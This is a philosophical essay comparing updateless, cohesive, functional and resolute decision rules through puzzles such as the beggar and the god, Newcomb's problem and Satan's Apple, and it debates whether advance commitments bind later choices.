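Under an updateless decision rule, one chooses the policy that looks best given the probabilities one held before making any observations, and follows it whatever one observes. In these puzzles, the hitchhiker would then pay the driver, Nesov's chooser would pay Omega, the card player would hide a low card, and the traveller would give to the beggar. Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates what Demski calls all-upside cases, in which this reasoning benefits the person who uses it, from mixed-upside cases, in which the gain goes to "other possible selves". When deciding, the chooser no longer believes that those other selves exist.

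The guide on LessWrong counts Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker as all-upside and counterfactual mugging as mixed-upside. The beggar and the god belongs with the mugging, and so does the card game. (In a symmetrical variant of the mugging, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, people who would pay come out ahead whichever way the coin lands.)

A reader of Demski's post objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both types of case. The reader thought the cases differ in whether the person deciding would be there at all if they chose otherwise. If the driver is reliable, a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches town to make the decision, but Nesov's chooser faces Omega after tails whether or not they would pay. Demski agreed and redrew the distinction so that an all-upside policy replaces some possibilities with definitely better ones, while a mixed-upside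 policy is a gamble.

With a reliable driver, the hitchhiker only has to compare losing $1,000 with being left in the desert, but the traveller has to know how common gods are, because the giving policy loses money if they are too rare. Demski regards the claim that mixed-upside policies have higher expected value as quite subjective because it depends entirely on one's starting beliefs. The difficulty is worse when a mathematical fact decides the coin's outcome, since it is unclear how much one should pretend not to know.

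Demski also notes that some decision theories follow the best policy in all-upside cases but not in mixed-upside ones, and thinks it unlikely that any natural theory would do the reverse. So someone can accept that the hitchhiker should pay without accepting that the traveller should give. The hitchhiker's rescue depended on being someone who would pay, while the traveller has received no similar benefit from being someone who would give.

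The table below compares the six puzzles. The costly branch is the one in which the plan requires a sacrifice. In the toxin puzzle, this is the branch where you have the money in the bank and have yet to drink the toxin.

| Puzzle | Who pays | Who gains | What the payer knows | Does the policy change the chance of the costly branch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The beggar and the god | The traveller who meets a beggar | The counterpart who meets a god | No god is coming today | No |
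| Counterfactual mugging | The chooser after tails | The counterpart after heads | The coin landed tails | No |
| The card game | The player with a low card | The counterpart with a high card | The card is low | No |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | The hitchhiker in town | The same person | The rescue has happened | Yes, it raises it |
| The toxin puzzle | The person who drinks | The same person | The money is already in the bank | Yes, it raises it |
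| A deterrent threat | The person whose threat failed | The counterpart whose threat worked | The threat has failed | Yes, it lowers it |

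## Decision rules that choose the whole plan first

### Von Korff's protocol

If the best plan calls for an act that looks like a mistake when the time comes, one response is to let the plan settle the matter. Von Korff's protocol does this for every choice a person has yet to make. The person works out now which policy for all their future decisions has the highest expected utility, judging by what they believe now, and then sticks to it. In symbols, they choose the policy π that maximises

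E[U | π],

where U is utility and the expectation uses the probabilities they hold while planning. When they later find themselves in a situation s, they do π(s), the act that the policy assigns to s, without working out the expected utility again.

A traveller who adopts the protocol at dawn plans to give, because the giving policy is better by 499.5 pennies on average with the usual figures (a 1,000-penny coin and even odds of a god). When a beggar appears at noon, the traveller has learned only which part of the plan applies, and so hands over the penny.

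Easwaran remarked that in some sense such a policy obviously has the highest expectation, since the protocol selects it for that. But this is true only as judged at the moment of planning, and the protocol works only if that moment stays fixed. If the traveller recalculated at noon, the best plan from then on would be to keep today's penny and give to every later beggar. A traveller who did this every day would never give. Someone who first hears of the protocol when a beggar is already in front of them will also keep the penny. The protocol simply assumes that a person should still follow an old plan when they could now do better by dropping it.

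### One box and a cigarette

Von Korff wanted a rule under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion case, where a lesion causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, 99% of people with the lesion get fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the person deciding, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

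Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational person cannot consistently take one box and smoke. In both cases, the act affects only whether the person gets a further thousand, not whether they get the million. The protocol offers a way around this argument, because a plan can be made early enough to affect a predictor but can never affect a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a causal decision theorist who is offered two binding commitments. She would accept a commitment to one-box, offered before the predictor makes the prediction, because it makes the million much more likely. She would decline a commitment to abstain from cigarettes, offered before the cancer spreads, because it costs her $1,000 and does nothing about the lesion.

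The protocol's calculations give the same answers. If the plan comes before a 99% accurate prediction, even a causal planner gets the same figures as an evidential theorist for Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. In the lesion case, suppose the person thinks there is a 20% chance that they have the lesion. Their chance of avoiding cancer is then 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.794 under either plan, so planning to smoke is worth $795,000 and planning to abstain is worth $794,000. The protocol therefore gives both answers von Korff wanted, if the plan comes before the prediction and the expected utility of a plan counts only what the plan causes.

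Without those conditions, the answers change. If the predictor acted before the planning began, then on a causal reading of "expected" the plan comes too late to affect what is in the box, so a follower of the protocol takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. On an evidential reading, a plan to one-box is still evidence that the box is full, so the follower takes one box no matter when the planning happens. But on that reading, if planning to smoke raises the probability of having the lesion by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss outweighs the $1,000 from smoking, and the best plan is to abstain.

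An evidential planner may still smoke if they already know how strongly they crave cigarettes. The lesion leads people to smoke by way of the craving, so once the planner has taken the craving into account, their plan is no further evidence about the lesion. *Functional Decision Theory* mentions that defences of this kind also lead an evidential theorist to take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. They do not when the plan comes first, because the plan then helps to cause the prediction.

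### A god who judged the traveller last year

Timing matters just as much in the traveller's case. Suppose the god examined the traveller's character last year, wrote down "giver" or "refuser", and will pay according to that record. The traveller adopts the protocol this morning. On the causal reading, the plan cannot change the record, so with even odds, planning to refuse is better by half a penny on average, however much the coin is worth. The traveller therefore plans to refuse, and keeps the penny when a beggar comes.

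On the evidential reading, the probability of a favourable record can depend on the plan. Call it g₁ for a traveller who plans to give and g₀ for one who plans to refuse. Giving is then the better plan when

p(g₁ − g₀)R > (1 − p)c,

which requires a difference of more than 0.001 with the usual figures. If the god reads characters correctly three times in four, and the traveller has no other evidence about their own character, giving is better by 249.5 pennies.

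A reformed miser, by contrast, remembers being mean last year and so already has a good idea of what the god wrote down. A plan made this morning to give is not evidence of a better record, so g₁ equals g₀ and the miser keeps the penny on either reading.

The god may have foreseen the miser's reform. That can change an evidential planner's choice but not a causal planner's. A comment on *Can you control the past?* describes "Son-of-CDT", the rule that a causal decision theorist would adopt to replace their own. People who follow it one-box only if the predictor makes the prediction after they adopt the rule, so they two-box against an earlier predictor, even one who could foresee that they would adopt it.

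*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) builds a case around this weakness. A wealthy program trades on the stock market. A researcher with a copy of its original code can release a virus that will cost the program and the researcher $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. After the researcher copies the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the program has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.

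Rewriting itself would protect the program, because the researcher could predict the rewrite from the old code. But a program that reasons causally treats the researcher's prediction as independent of what it does now, so the only effect it expects from the rewrite is the risk of losing $150 million instead of $100 million. On one way of drawing the causal connections, it would even pay $49 million to prevent the change. A traveller who plans to refuse because the god's record is already complete reasons the same way.

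### Two followers and a Kantian result

Easwaran thought the protocol had even stranger results when several people follow it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose it is common knowledge between the players that both follow von Korff's protocol.

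If each player treats the other's plan as independent of their own and thinks the other will cooperate with probability q, planning to cooperate is worth 2q and planning to defect is worth 2q + 1, so both defect and get 1. But if each assumes that the other will reach the same choice by the same procedure, the only possible results are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both cooperate. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s, rather than with certainty, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better whenever s is above three quarters.

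The protocol's verdicts on these cases are as follows:

| Case | Causal reading | Evidential reading |
|---|---|---|
| Beggar, god judges after the planning | Give | Give |
| Beggar, god judged before the planning | Keep the penny | Give, if the plan is good enough evidence of the record |
| Newcomb's problem, prediction after the planning | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, prediction before the planning | Both boxes | One box |
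| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain, unless the planner already knows their craving |
| Prisoner's dilemma with another follower | Defect | Cooperate |

People who follow Von Korff's procedure give, one-box, smoke and cooperate. A causal planner who plans early enough does the first three but defects. An evidential planner does all four only if they both plan early or face a suitable predictor, and know themselves well enough to still smoke. Easwaran saw that cooperation also requires assuming that other people who follow the procedure will make the same choices.

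Easwaran also saw a resemblance to Kant, who held that people should act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that they could will everyone to follow. He suggested that if the protocol is part of being rational, rational people should always act on a maxim that they can, consistently with their own goals, intend all rational people to follow. Neither player in the dilemma would choose a world in which everyone defects over one in which everyone cooperates. But Kant thought his requirement applied to people whatever they wanted, whereas these two cooperate only because each expects to gain.

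*Notes on "Can you control the past"* points out that the assumption of matching choices requires the players to share only a procedure for making this decision. They could differ in every other respect.

However, the same procedure can lead to different choices when people's circumstances differ. Suppose a rich follower and a poor one are each deciding whether to help neighbours in need. The rich one expects never to need help and can intend that nobody give any, but the poor one cannot. They would have agreed if they had planned before finding out who would be rich. Once they know, neither can treat their own choice as a guide to the other's, and the Kantian result no longer follows.

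None of this affects the original story. The traveller gives because a god can predict the traveller, and the rule the beggar follows makes no difference.

### Resolute choice

Philosophers discussed a similar rule well before 2007. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person chooses the plan that looks best at the outset and later carries it out because they chose it, even if another option would look better on a fresh calculation.

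A resolute traveller compares the policies at dawn, resolves to give, and hands over the penny at noon because of that resolution. A god who responds to the resolution will pay this traveller on the other half of days. But a traveller who overslept and made no plan has no resolution to keep, so resolute choice gives them no reason to hand a beggar a penny. It gives Nesov's chooser no reason to pay either.

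In Gauthier's version, the plan is binding only under certain conditions. By his 1994 test, a traveller who meets a beggar on a single day should keep the penny. Travellers who accept this test can foresee at dawn that they will not give, so they cannot sincerely resolve to do so. Like Gauthier's farmer, they miss out on a favourable gamble because they would not accept its bad outcome. They average nothing, compared with 499.5 pennies a day for McClennen's traveller.

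### Following a plan that nobody made

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejected the idea that bad results for people who cannot bind themselves are no objection to a decision theory. He proposed cohesive decision theory, which does not require an earlier plan. It tells people to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to.

The rule ranks comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem a person could face, where a decision problem consists of the person's current beliefs, their utilities and the acts open to them. Each strategy CS has a cohesive expected utility,

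CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w. The term ic(w : CS) is the probability of w, by the person's starting beliefs, on the supposition that they follow the strategy, and iu(w) is the utility they would initially have assigned to w. The person should perform the act that the highest-scoring strategy assigns to their present problem.

Suppose a traveller initially believes that a god is as likely as a beggar on any given day. Strategies that prescribe giving to a beggar score 499.5 pennies a day more than otherwise identical strategies that prescribe refusing. At noon the traveller is certain that a beggar has come. This certainty is part of the decision problem, so it determines which entry of the strategy applies, but it doesn't affect how the strategies rank. The traveller therefore gives, even if they have never thought about beggars and gods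 before. As Meacham stresses, the rule requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, which sets it apart from the theories of Gauthier and McClennen.

The formula does not specify how to suppose that one follows a strategy, and Meacham allows both a causal and an evidential version. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) summarises the rule as doing what you would have wanted to bind yourself to do at the beginning of your life, before anyone made any predictions. On that reading, even the causal version can treat the god's judgement last year as an effect of the traveller's strategy, because if the traveller had been bound to give since birth, the god would have seen a giver.

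Cohesive decision theory has an awkward consequence when people are unlikely to follow the best strategy. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but thinks she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under this theory she should go. Similarly, the giving policy is worth 499.5 pennies only to a traveller who will hand over the penny, because a reliable god pays nothing to someone who would lose their nerve in front of the beggar.

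Meacham also sketched a global version, in which each agent picks the best set of strategies, one for every possible agent, and then plays their own part in it. If the players are selfish, this does not lead to von Korff's Kantian result. That result requires everyone in the same position to use the same strategy, while the global version allows their strategies to differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, the set that is best for me has me defecting while you cooperate, and the set that is best for you is the reverse, so if we each play our own part, we both defect.

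### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai reached a similar rule in 2009 by thinking of the chooser as a computer program. The program's input represents everything the chooser remembers and perceives, and its output is the act. Dai's chooser evaluates an output by considering what would follow if the program returned it on that input. One consequence is that anyone who accurately works out what the program does with that input would arrive at the same output.

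The traveller's day has two branches. In the branch with a beggar, which has weight 1 − p, the program receives the input "beggar", and returning "give" costs c. In the branch with a god, which has weight p, the god works out what the program would return on the input "beggar" and pays R if the answer is "give". When the program receives the input "beggar", it compares its two possible outputs. "Give" scores pR − (1 − p)c and "keep" scores 0, so the traveller gives. The input specifies which case the program must decide, but it does not change the weights of the branches.

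Dai's original version chooses an output for the input it has received. A later version chooses a whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, and M(f, E) is the weight that the program gives to E on the supposition that it implements f. The program finds the policy with the highest score before considering any input, and then applies that policy to whatever input arrives. The traveller faces a decision on only one input, so both versions give the beggar a penny.

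An updateless chooser still uses evidence. In one of Dai's examples, a program must output the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The best policy is to output 1/2 before the first draw and, if the first ball is red, 4/9 before the second. Someone who revised their beliefs after each draw would give the same answers. The two approaches agree because the program's output after a red ball doesn't affect its score in the histories where the first ball was white. On the road, by contrast, what the traveller does with a beggar greatly affects what happens with a god.

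A traveller who follows Dai's rule also gives the penny when the god made the judgement last year, provided the god did so by working out what the traveller's program would return. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the rule combines choosing policies instead of acts with supposing a change in what the algorithm returns wherever it runs, instead of a change in a single physical act. Choosing policies is not enough by itself. If the trading program chose policies but still reasoned causally, it would keep paying the researcher who has its original code.

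### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory develops the idea of supposing a different output. A functional decision theorist regards their decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented the theory in a philosophy journal in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, whose online text describes it as a generalisation of Dai's theory.

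*Functional Decision Theory* compares a person and an accurate predictor to two calculators. If both calculators work properly, they will give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. A predictor's forecast depends in this way on the person's decision function, but a lesion does not, because it computes nothing about the person's choice. The functional decision theorist therefore one-boxes and smokes, as von Korff wanted, and it does not matter whether the planning or the prediction came first.

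The rule in the paper is to choose the act a that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(x) = a)],

where V is the value of the outcome, x is the observation, and FDT(x) is the output of the decision function on x. (This leaves out the function's other inputs, which describe the person's model of the world.) Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the theory is structurally very close to causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist holds fixed whatever the act does not influence, and a functional decision theorist holds fixed whatever the output of the decision procedure does not influence.

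When the traveller meets a beggar, the input x is "beggar". The traveller first supposes that the function returns "give" on this input. In the model, the traveller then loses the penny if a beggar comes, with probability 1 − p, and receives R if a god comes, with probability p. If the function instead returns "keep", both amounts are zero. Giving is therefore better under the same condition as at dawn.

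As written, the formula selects an act, but it differs from the noon calculation because it uses the observation only to determine which output the traveller considers changing. The probability of a god stays at p. If the traveller also revised the probabilities after seeing the beggar, the god's branch would drop out of the calculation and giving would be worth −c, even though the god's answer depends on the same function. So the traveller gives because the rule does not update on the observation, and choosing whole policies is not essential to the result.

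Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects policies, and say in a footnote that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. In one such problem, two travellers share a decision function, and each meets a beggar, one on the north road and one on the south. A god will give both travellers a gold coin if exactly one of them gives to a beggar.

If the function selects acts, the northern traveller considers only its output for the north road. If they think the southern traveller is equally likely to give or refuse, their chance of a coin is one half either way, so keeping the penny is better. The southern traveller reasons the same way, so both refuse and neither gets a coin. A function that selects policies can compare "give in the north, keep in the south" with the alternatives and get the travellers two coins for one penny. The reverse policy is equally good,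 but two travellers with the same function will break the tie in the same way.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

A function's output is a mathematical fact. If the traveller's function returns "give" when its input is "beggar", it could not have returned "keep", just as 6,288 + 1,048 could not have been 7,337. Yet functional decision theory requires the traveller to work out what would happen if it returned "keep". Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to do this. He had reviewed their paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions.

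Schwarz sees difficulties in asking the traveller to suppose something impossible. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, where whatever follows from the supposition counts as true under it. But everything follows from a contradiction, so if the traveller reasoned this way, supposing that the function returns "keep" would imply both that the god pays and that the god does not. The traveller also presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which rules out the supposition. If they made it anyway while keeping that certainty, their probabilities would no longer obey the laws of probability.

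The third difficulty is that the supposition is about a general function, and it is unclear whether the function's outputs for other problems stay the same. Suppose that if its output for the traveller had been to keep the penny, its output for Parfit's hitchhiker would have been to refuse to pay. The consequences of keeping a penny could then include dying in the desert, and the traveller would be giving to beggars because of the benefits of paying drivers.

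*Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges that the theory's main drawback is the lack of a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions, but calls the problem technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. A functional decision theorist also doesn't need a general account, only answers to questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the function returned something else, and people seem to answer these fairly well. The paper's formula takes a map of these dependencies as given, just as causal decision theory does with a map of causes. Yudkowsky and Soares call drawing such maps perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

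The comparison with conjectures is most convincing before the traveller has worked out what the function returns, because a mathematician who asks what would follow from an unproved conjecture does not know that it is false. A traveller who knows that they follow functional decision theory, and that it recommends giving, would be supposing something they know to be impossible if they asked what would follow from the function returning "refuse".

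*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) offers a possible approach, representing both the policy and its surroundings as programs. One could write the traveller's day as a program that uses the policy twice, once when the beggar appears and once when the god judges. Running it with the giving policy and then with the refusing policy would show what each is worth, and neither run involves a contradiction.

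But someone still has to decide where the world's program uses the traveller's policy. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a variant in which people imagine using a different decision function, and they found that it left the same problem. The predictor models the person's actual function, so the person must also imagine the predictor's model changing to match, which leaves the link between the two unexplained.

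The story avoids much of this difficulty by stipulating what the god responds to. Schwarz himself asks why the supposition could not be "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem", which is an ordinary claim that might be true or false. The traveller can suppose that they are a giver, and the story says that the god pays givers. The objection is more serious for someone who meets an unfamiliar god and must work out whether its judgement depends on their decision function or is only correlated with it, as a lesion is.

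### How the rules differ

Under all these rules except Gauthier's, a traveller who plans at dawn should give the penny if the god then makes an accurate judgement. The rules differ in whose beliefs they use to evaluate the policy, how they connect a policy with its outcomes, and whether the traveller must actually have made a plan.

| Rule | Beliefs that judge the policy | Link between policy and outcome | Actual earlier plan? |
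|---|---|---|---|
| Von Korff's protocol | The person's own when they adopt the protocol | Causal or evidential, with an added assumption about other followers | Required |
| Resolute choice | The person's own when they adopt the plan | Causal or evidential | Required |
| Cohesive decision theory | The person's starting beliefs | Causal or evidential, depending on the version | Not required |
| Updateless decision theory | The weights built into the program before any input | What follows from the program's output | Not required |
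| Functional decision theory | The person's model of the world, without updating on the observation | Whatever depends on the decision function's output | Not required |

If the rule doesn't require people to have made a plan, its probabilities must come from something other than a planning session. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs a person ever had, and prefers the beliefs they ought to have had with no evidence. A traveller who planned at dawn can use the odds they accepted then. One who never planned needs another way to estimate how common gods were before the beggar appeared, and if that estimate is below 1 in 1,001, they should keep the penny under the rule.

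The link between policy and outcome matters most when the prediction is very old. Suppose the god judged the traveller before the traveller was born. The traveller's strategy could not have caused that judgement, so the causal version of cohesive decision theory recommends keeping the penny. The evidential version recommends giving if following a strategy of giving is good enough evidence of a favourable judgement. Dai's rule and functional decision theory recommend giving if the god worked out what the traveller's decision procedure would return. If the god relied on the family's reputation, both recommend keeping the penny, because the reputation would have been the same whatever the procedure returned.

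## Whether a plan made in advance still has authority

Cohesive, updateless and functional decision theory tell travellers to give even if they never made a plan. One common defence of this advice appeals to commitment:

1. At dawn, the traveller would have committed to giving, had there been a way to do so.
2. A good decision rule makes such devices unnecessary, because it tells people to do whatever they would have committed to doing.
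3. So the traveller should give when a beggar comes.

With the usual figures, the first step looks secure. If the god responds to a device that forces the traveller to pay, that device would be worth up to 499.5 pennies at dawn to a traveller who would otherwise refuse.

But whether the traveller would accept the device depends on when it is offered. Suppose a shepherd tells the traveller at ten o'clock that the figure around the next bend is almost certainly a beggar. If this leaves the chance of a god below 1 in 1,001, the traveller would then turn the device down, and by noon they would certainly do so. The argument relies on the traveller's answer at dawn, so it needs a reason to prefer that answer to the later, better informed ones.

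### A contract that nobody signed

Many people accept that the traveller would have made a commitment, but reply that the traveller never actually made one. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point against John Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973). Rawls had defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they were temporarily ignorant of their own talents and tastes. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", rather than a weak kind of contract.

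In one of Dworkin's examples, I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, when I didn't know its value. On Tuesday I learn it is valuable. A court could not fairly make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday merely because I would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin also distinguished antecedent interest from actual interest, which is close to the distinction between ex ante and ex post. Betting on a horse may be in my antecedent interest before the race, but not at the same odds after it stumbles at the first turn. A traveller who made no plan and now sees a beggar is like someone who placed no bet and has just watched the horse stumble.

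Dworkin thought that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters that the man would agree to a transfusion if he were awake. But that hypothetical consent concerns what the man would want in his present circumstances, and the traveller at noon is awake and wants to keep the penny.

In other cases, people mention what someone would have agreed to in order to point out a separate reason. Two poker players might discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. If one says that the other would have agreed in advance to throw in such a hand, the point is that throwing it in is fair. A defender of giving could likewise say that the imaginary commitment only draws attention to a reason the traveller has anyway. That reason cannot be fairness, since the traveller is purely self-interested. It has to be that giving was the better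 policy at dawn. But the argument was supposed to show that this still matters at noon, so the defender cannot assume it.

Even a real resolution may not bind the traveller as a contract would. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone who is bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself. A traveller who resolved at dawn to give has promised the beggar nothing, and no god is relying on his resolution today.

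In Newcomb's problem, people who take only one box, as if they had committed to doing so, will probably find a million dollars in it, so the predictor has in effect treated them as committed. Travellers who keep the penny learn that they were not the committed type, but they lose nothing today by keeping it.

### Rules whose followers would prefer another rule

One can defend the second step of the argument without an imaginary contract. If people who follow a decision rule can see in advance that they would rather follow a different one, something may be wrong with the rule.

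Meacham makes this precise by developing an idea of the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Everything that a rule's followers would do, in every decision problem they might face, counts as a single strategy. The rule is self-recommending, given a set of beliefs and values, if this strategy is among those the rule ranks highest.

A rule can fail to be self-recommending without this being a problem. Someone might know that a coin landed heads but expect to forget this before they can bet on it. They would now prefer that their later self always bet on heads, rather than bet sensibly given what they will then believe. Similarly, someone who cares about other people's happiness but expects to care only about money later has reason to want their later self to follow a different strategy. Meacham therefore sets such people aside, along with those who expect to break the rule.

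None of these exceptions covers the traveller. At dawn, someone who follows causal or evidential decision theory and expects to refuse would judge giving to be worth 499.5 pennies more than refusing. Meacham considers failures like this a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for a better rule.

Von Korff's god cares only about what the traveller would do with a beggar, and refusing is not the best choice when judged at dawn by the refuser's own theory. This answers a possible objection, that any rule can be made to look bad by inventing a being who punishes its followers. A god who paid only people who had never heard of updateless decision theory would be bad for those who follow it, but nobody could please that god by acting differently on the road.

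A stronger objection, from *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, is that people should treat their own future acts like the acts of another agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, I may wish I could make my partner cooperate, but that does not show that my partner chooses badly by defecting. Similarly, the traveller may wish at dawn to control what they do at noon, even if their choice at noon is not a mistake.

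The comparison is imperfect because the prisoners want different things, while the traveller wants pennies for the same person all day. But the traveller's plan and act still conflict. Whether that is a defect in the traveller's rule depends on whether we should judge a decision rule by the acts it recommends when the time comes or by how well someone could expect to do by adopting it.

### Keeping faith with an earlier self

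*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (Elias Schmied, 2026) suggests a way to pay without calling the payment rational in the ordinary sense. Schmied invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who later pays is cooperating with their past self. Schmied uses the term "commitment theory" for the study of what the great commitment covers, and separates it from decision theory. A traveller who had made the commitment could admit that handing over the penny is a losing act and do it anyway out of loyalty to their past self.

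In a comment on the post, Easwaran again defended judging the act separately from the procedure for deciding, and said that causal and functional decision theory are each right about one of them. He compared the disagreement between the two theories to the one between act utilitarians, who judge each act by its consequences, and rule utilitarians, who judge an act by whether it follows the rules with the best consequences.

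Wei Dai thought Schmied was conceding too much. He did not want to accept that people should make their future selves act irrationally before ruling out the simpler account that they should always act rationally. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one about decisions and the other about commitments. He also said he does not think the new framing ultimately works, and that he offered it mainly to make the advice easier to accept.

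Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that causal decision theorists who make a great commitment will only arrive at Son-of-CDT, which does not cover predictions made before the commitment. Schmied answered that nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves accurately enough for this to matter. That is plausible in ordinary life, but it does not apply to a god who studied the traveller last year.

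The commitment is also rather loose. When a reader worried about accidentally agreeing to something crazy, Schmied replied that people who discover such a consequence can decide that they never meant it. A traveller who sees a beggar could say the same about the penny, and a god who foresaw this would not pay. Another reader was willing to give up a few hundred dollars for a past self, but not to burn to death. Perhaps most people's loyalty would extend to a penny. But a traveller who first hears of the great commitment while looking at a beggar has no reason under the proposal to pay, because no earlier self made it.

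### The binding principle

Someone can also accept that commitment devices are useful and still resist the second step. On this view, a person who does badly because they lack such a device is unlucky in their abilities, and their decision rule is not to blame.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend this view in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* with a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. Eve likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10.

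Eve is better off taking any given piece, whatever she does about the others, because one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. If she is sure that no choice influences the others, she will therefore take them all and end up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by taking none. If she could bind herself to a plan, she could take the first million pieces and stop.

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve is perfectly rational. They reject a further norm for whole sequences of choices, because people only face particular decisions at particular times, and they think such a norm would not motivate anyone. To make this easier to accept, they imagine an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. The 37th adviser cannot affect what the others do, so he should advise her to take piece 37. They conclude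 that rational people who cannot bind themselves may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

Meacham generalizes this into the binding principle, which he says the three philosophers confirmed to him. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for people who cannot bind themselves. Being able to bind oneself here means having an extra option that leads straight to the results of a chosen strategy, not having a stronger will.

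The principle protects a traveller who refuses beggars, as long as the god judges after dawn. Such a traveller would bind themselves if they could and collect the gold, so they are poor because they lack that option. The principle does not protect a causal decision theorist if the god judged last year. This traveller would decline even a free binding device, since it could not change the god's record, and so would miss the gold whether or not they could bind themselves.

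Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. A better result in one situation doesn't excuse a theory's bad result in another, and adding a binding option creates a different situation. He compares the principle to an excuse that some causal decision theorists offer for Death in Damascus, where people who lean toward one city keep finding a reason to prefer the other. The excuse is that a person who could toss a coin that Death cannot predict would avoid this trouble. But that person would also have an even chance of surviving, instead of almost none, and so would be in a much better position than the person in the original story. Meacham adds that omniscience would help too, but we can't ignore a theory's bad results for people who lack it.

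Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that if no decision rule could avoid a bad result without a binding option, the result is not a fault in any particular rule. This doesn't excuse standard decision theory in Eve's case, because cohesive decision theory allows her to stop after finitely many pieces. It also doesn't excuse the traveller who refuses, since someone who follows cohesive decision theory gets the god's gold without binding themselves. By Meacham's standard, missing the gold counts against causal and evidential decision theory, though he allows that one of them could still be the best theory overall.

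Eve's loss is harder to excuse than the traveller's, because she is certain to end up worse off than if she had taken nothing. A traveller who refuses a beggar ends the day a penny better off than one who gives, and has given up only a gamble they would gladly have taken at dawn. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek add that people like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of deals that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Someone might try this on the traveller by selling them a commitment device at dawn and the key to it at noon, but a traveller who looked ahead would know they would buy the key, and so would not pay for the device. One can therefore reject the binding principle because of Eve and still doubt that refusing a beggar is a comparable failure.

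### Good dispositions and bad acts

The binding principle separates having a useful ability from being rational. Lewis and Parfit separated having a useful disposition from acting rationally. They thought a rational person could have good reason to acquire a disposition that leads to irrational acts.

Parfit's best-known illustration, in *Reasons and Persons*, comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally. Parfit could say the same if the traveller took a pill at dawn that made him generous to beggars.

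Gauthier wanted a closer connection between the two, but giving on a single day also fails his 1994 test. All three philosophers can therefore agree that the traveller should keep the penny, though they disagree about the toxin puzzle.

Defenders of giving need a stronger principle than Gauthier's, namely that if a disposition was worth acquiring on the information one had earlier, it is rational to act on it later, however things turned out. This principle sets no limit on the size of the loss. If the god's prize were large enough, the traveller should hand over even their life savings to a beggar who asked for them. People who are happy to give a penny may be less happy with this, although the reasoning is the same.

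The principle also has to specify which earlier information counts. A reader of Schmied's post described a theory that uses a "critical point" to specify this. Under this theory, an agent should ask which disposition an ideally rational person would have adopted with the information the agent had at that point. The traveller gives if the critical point is dawn, even if they never thought about the matter then, but refuses if it comes after the beggar has appeared.

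### Rationality at a single moment

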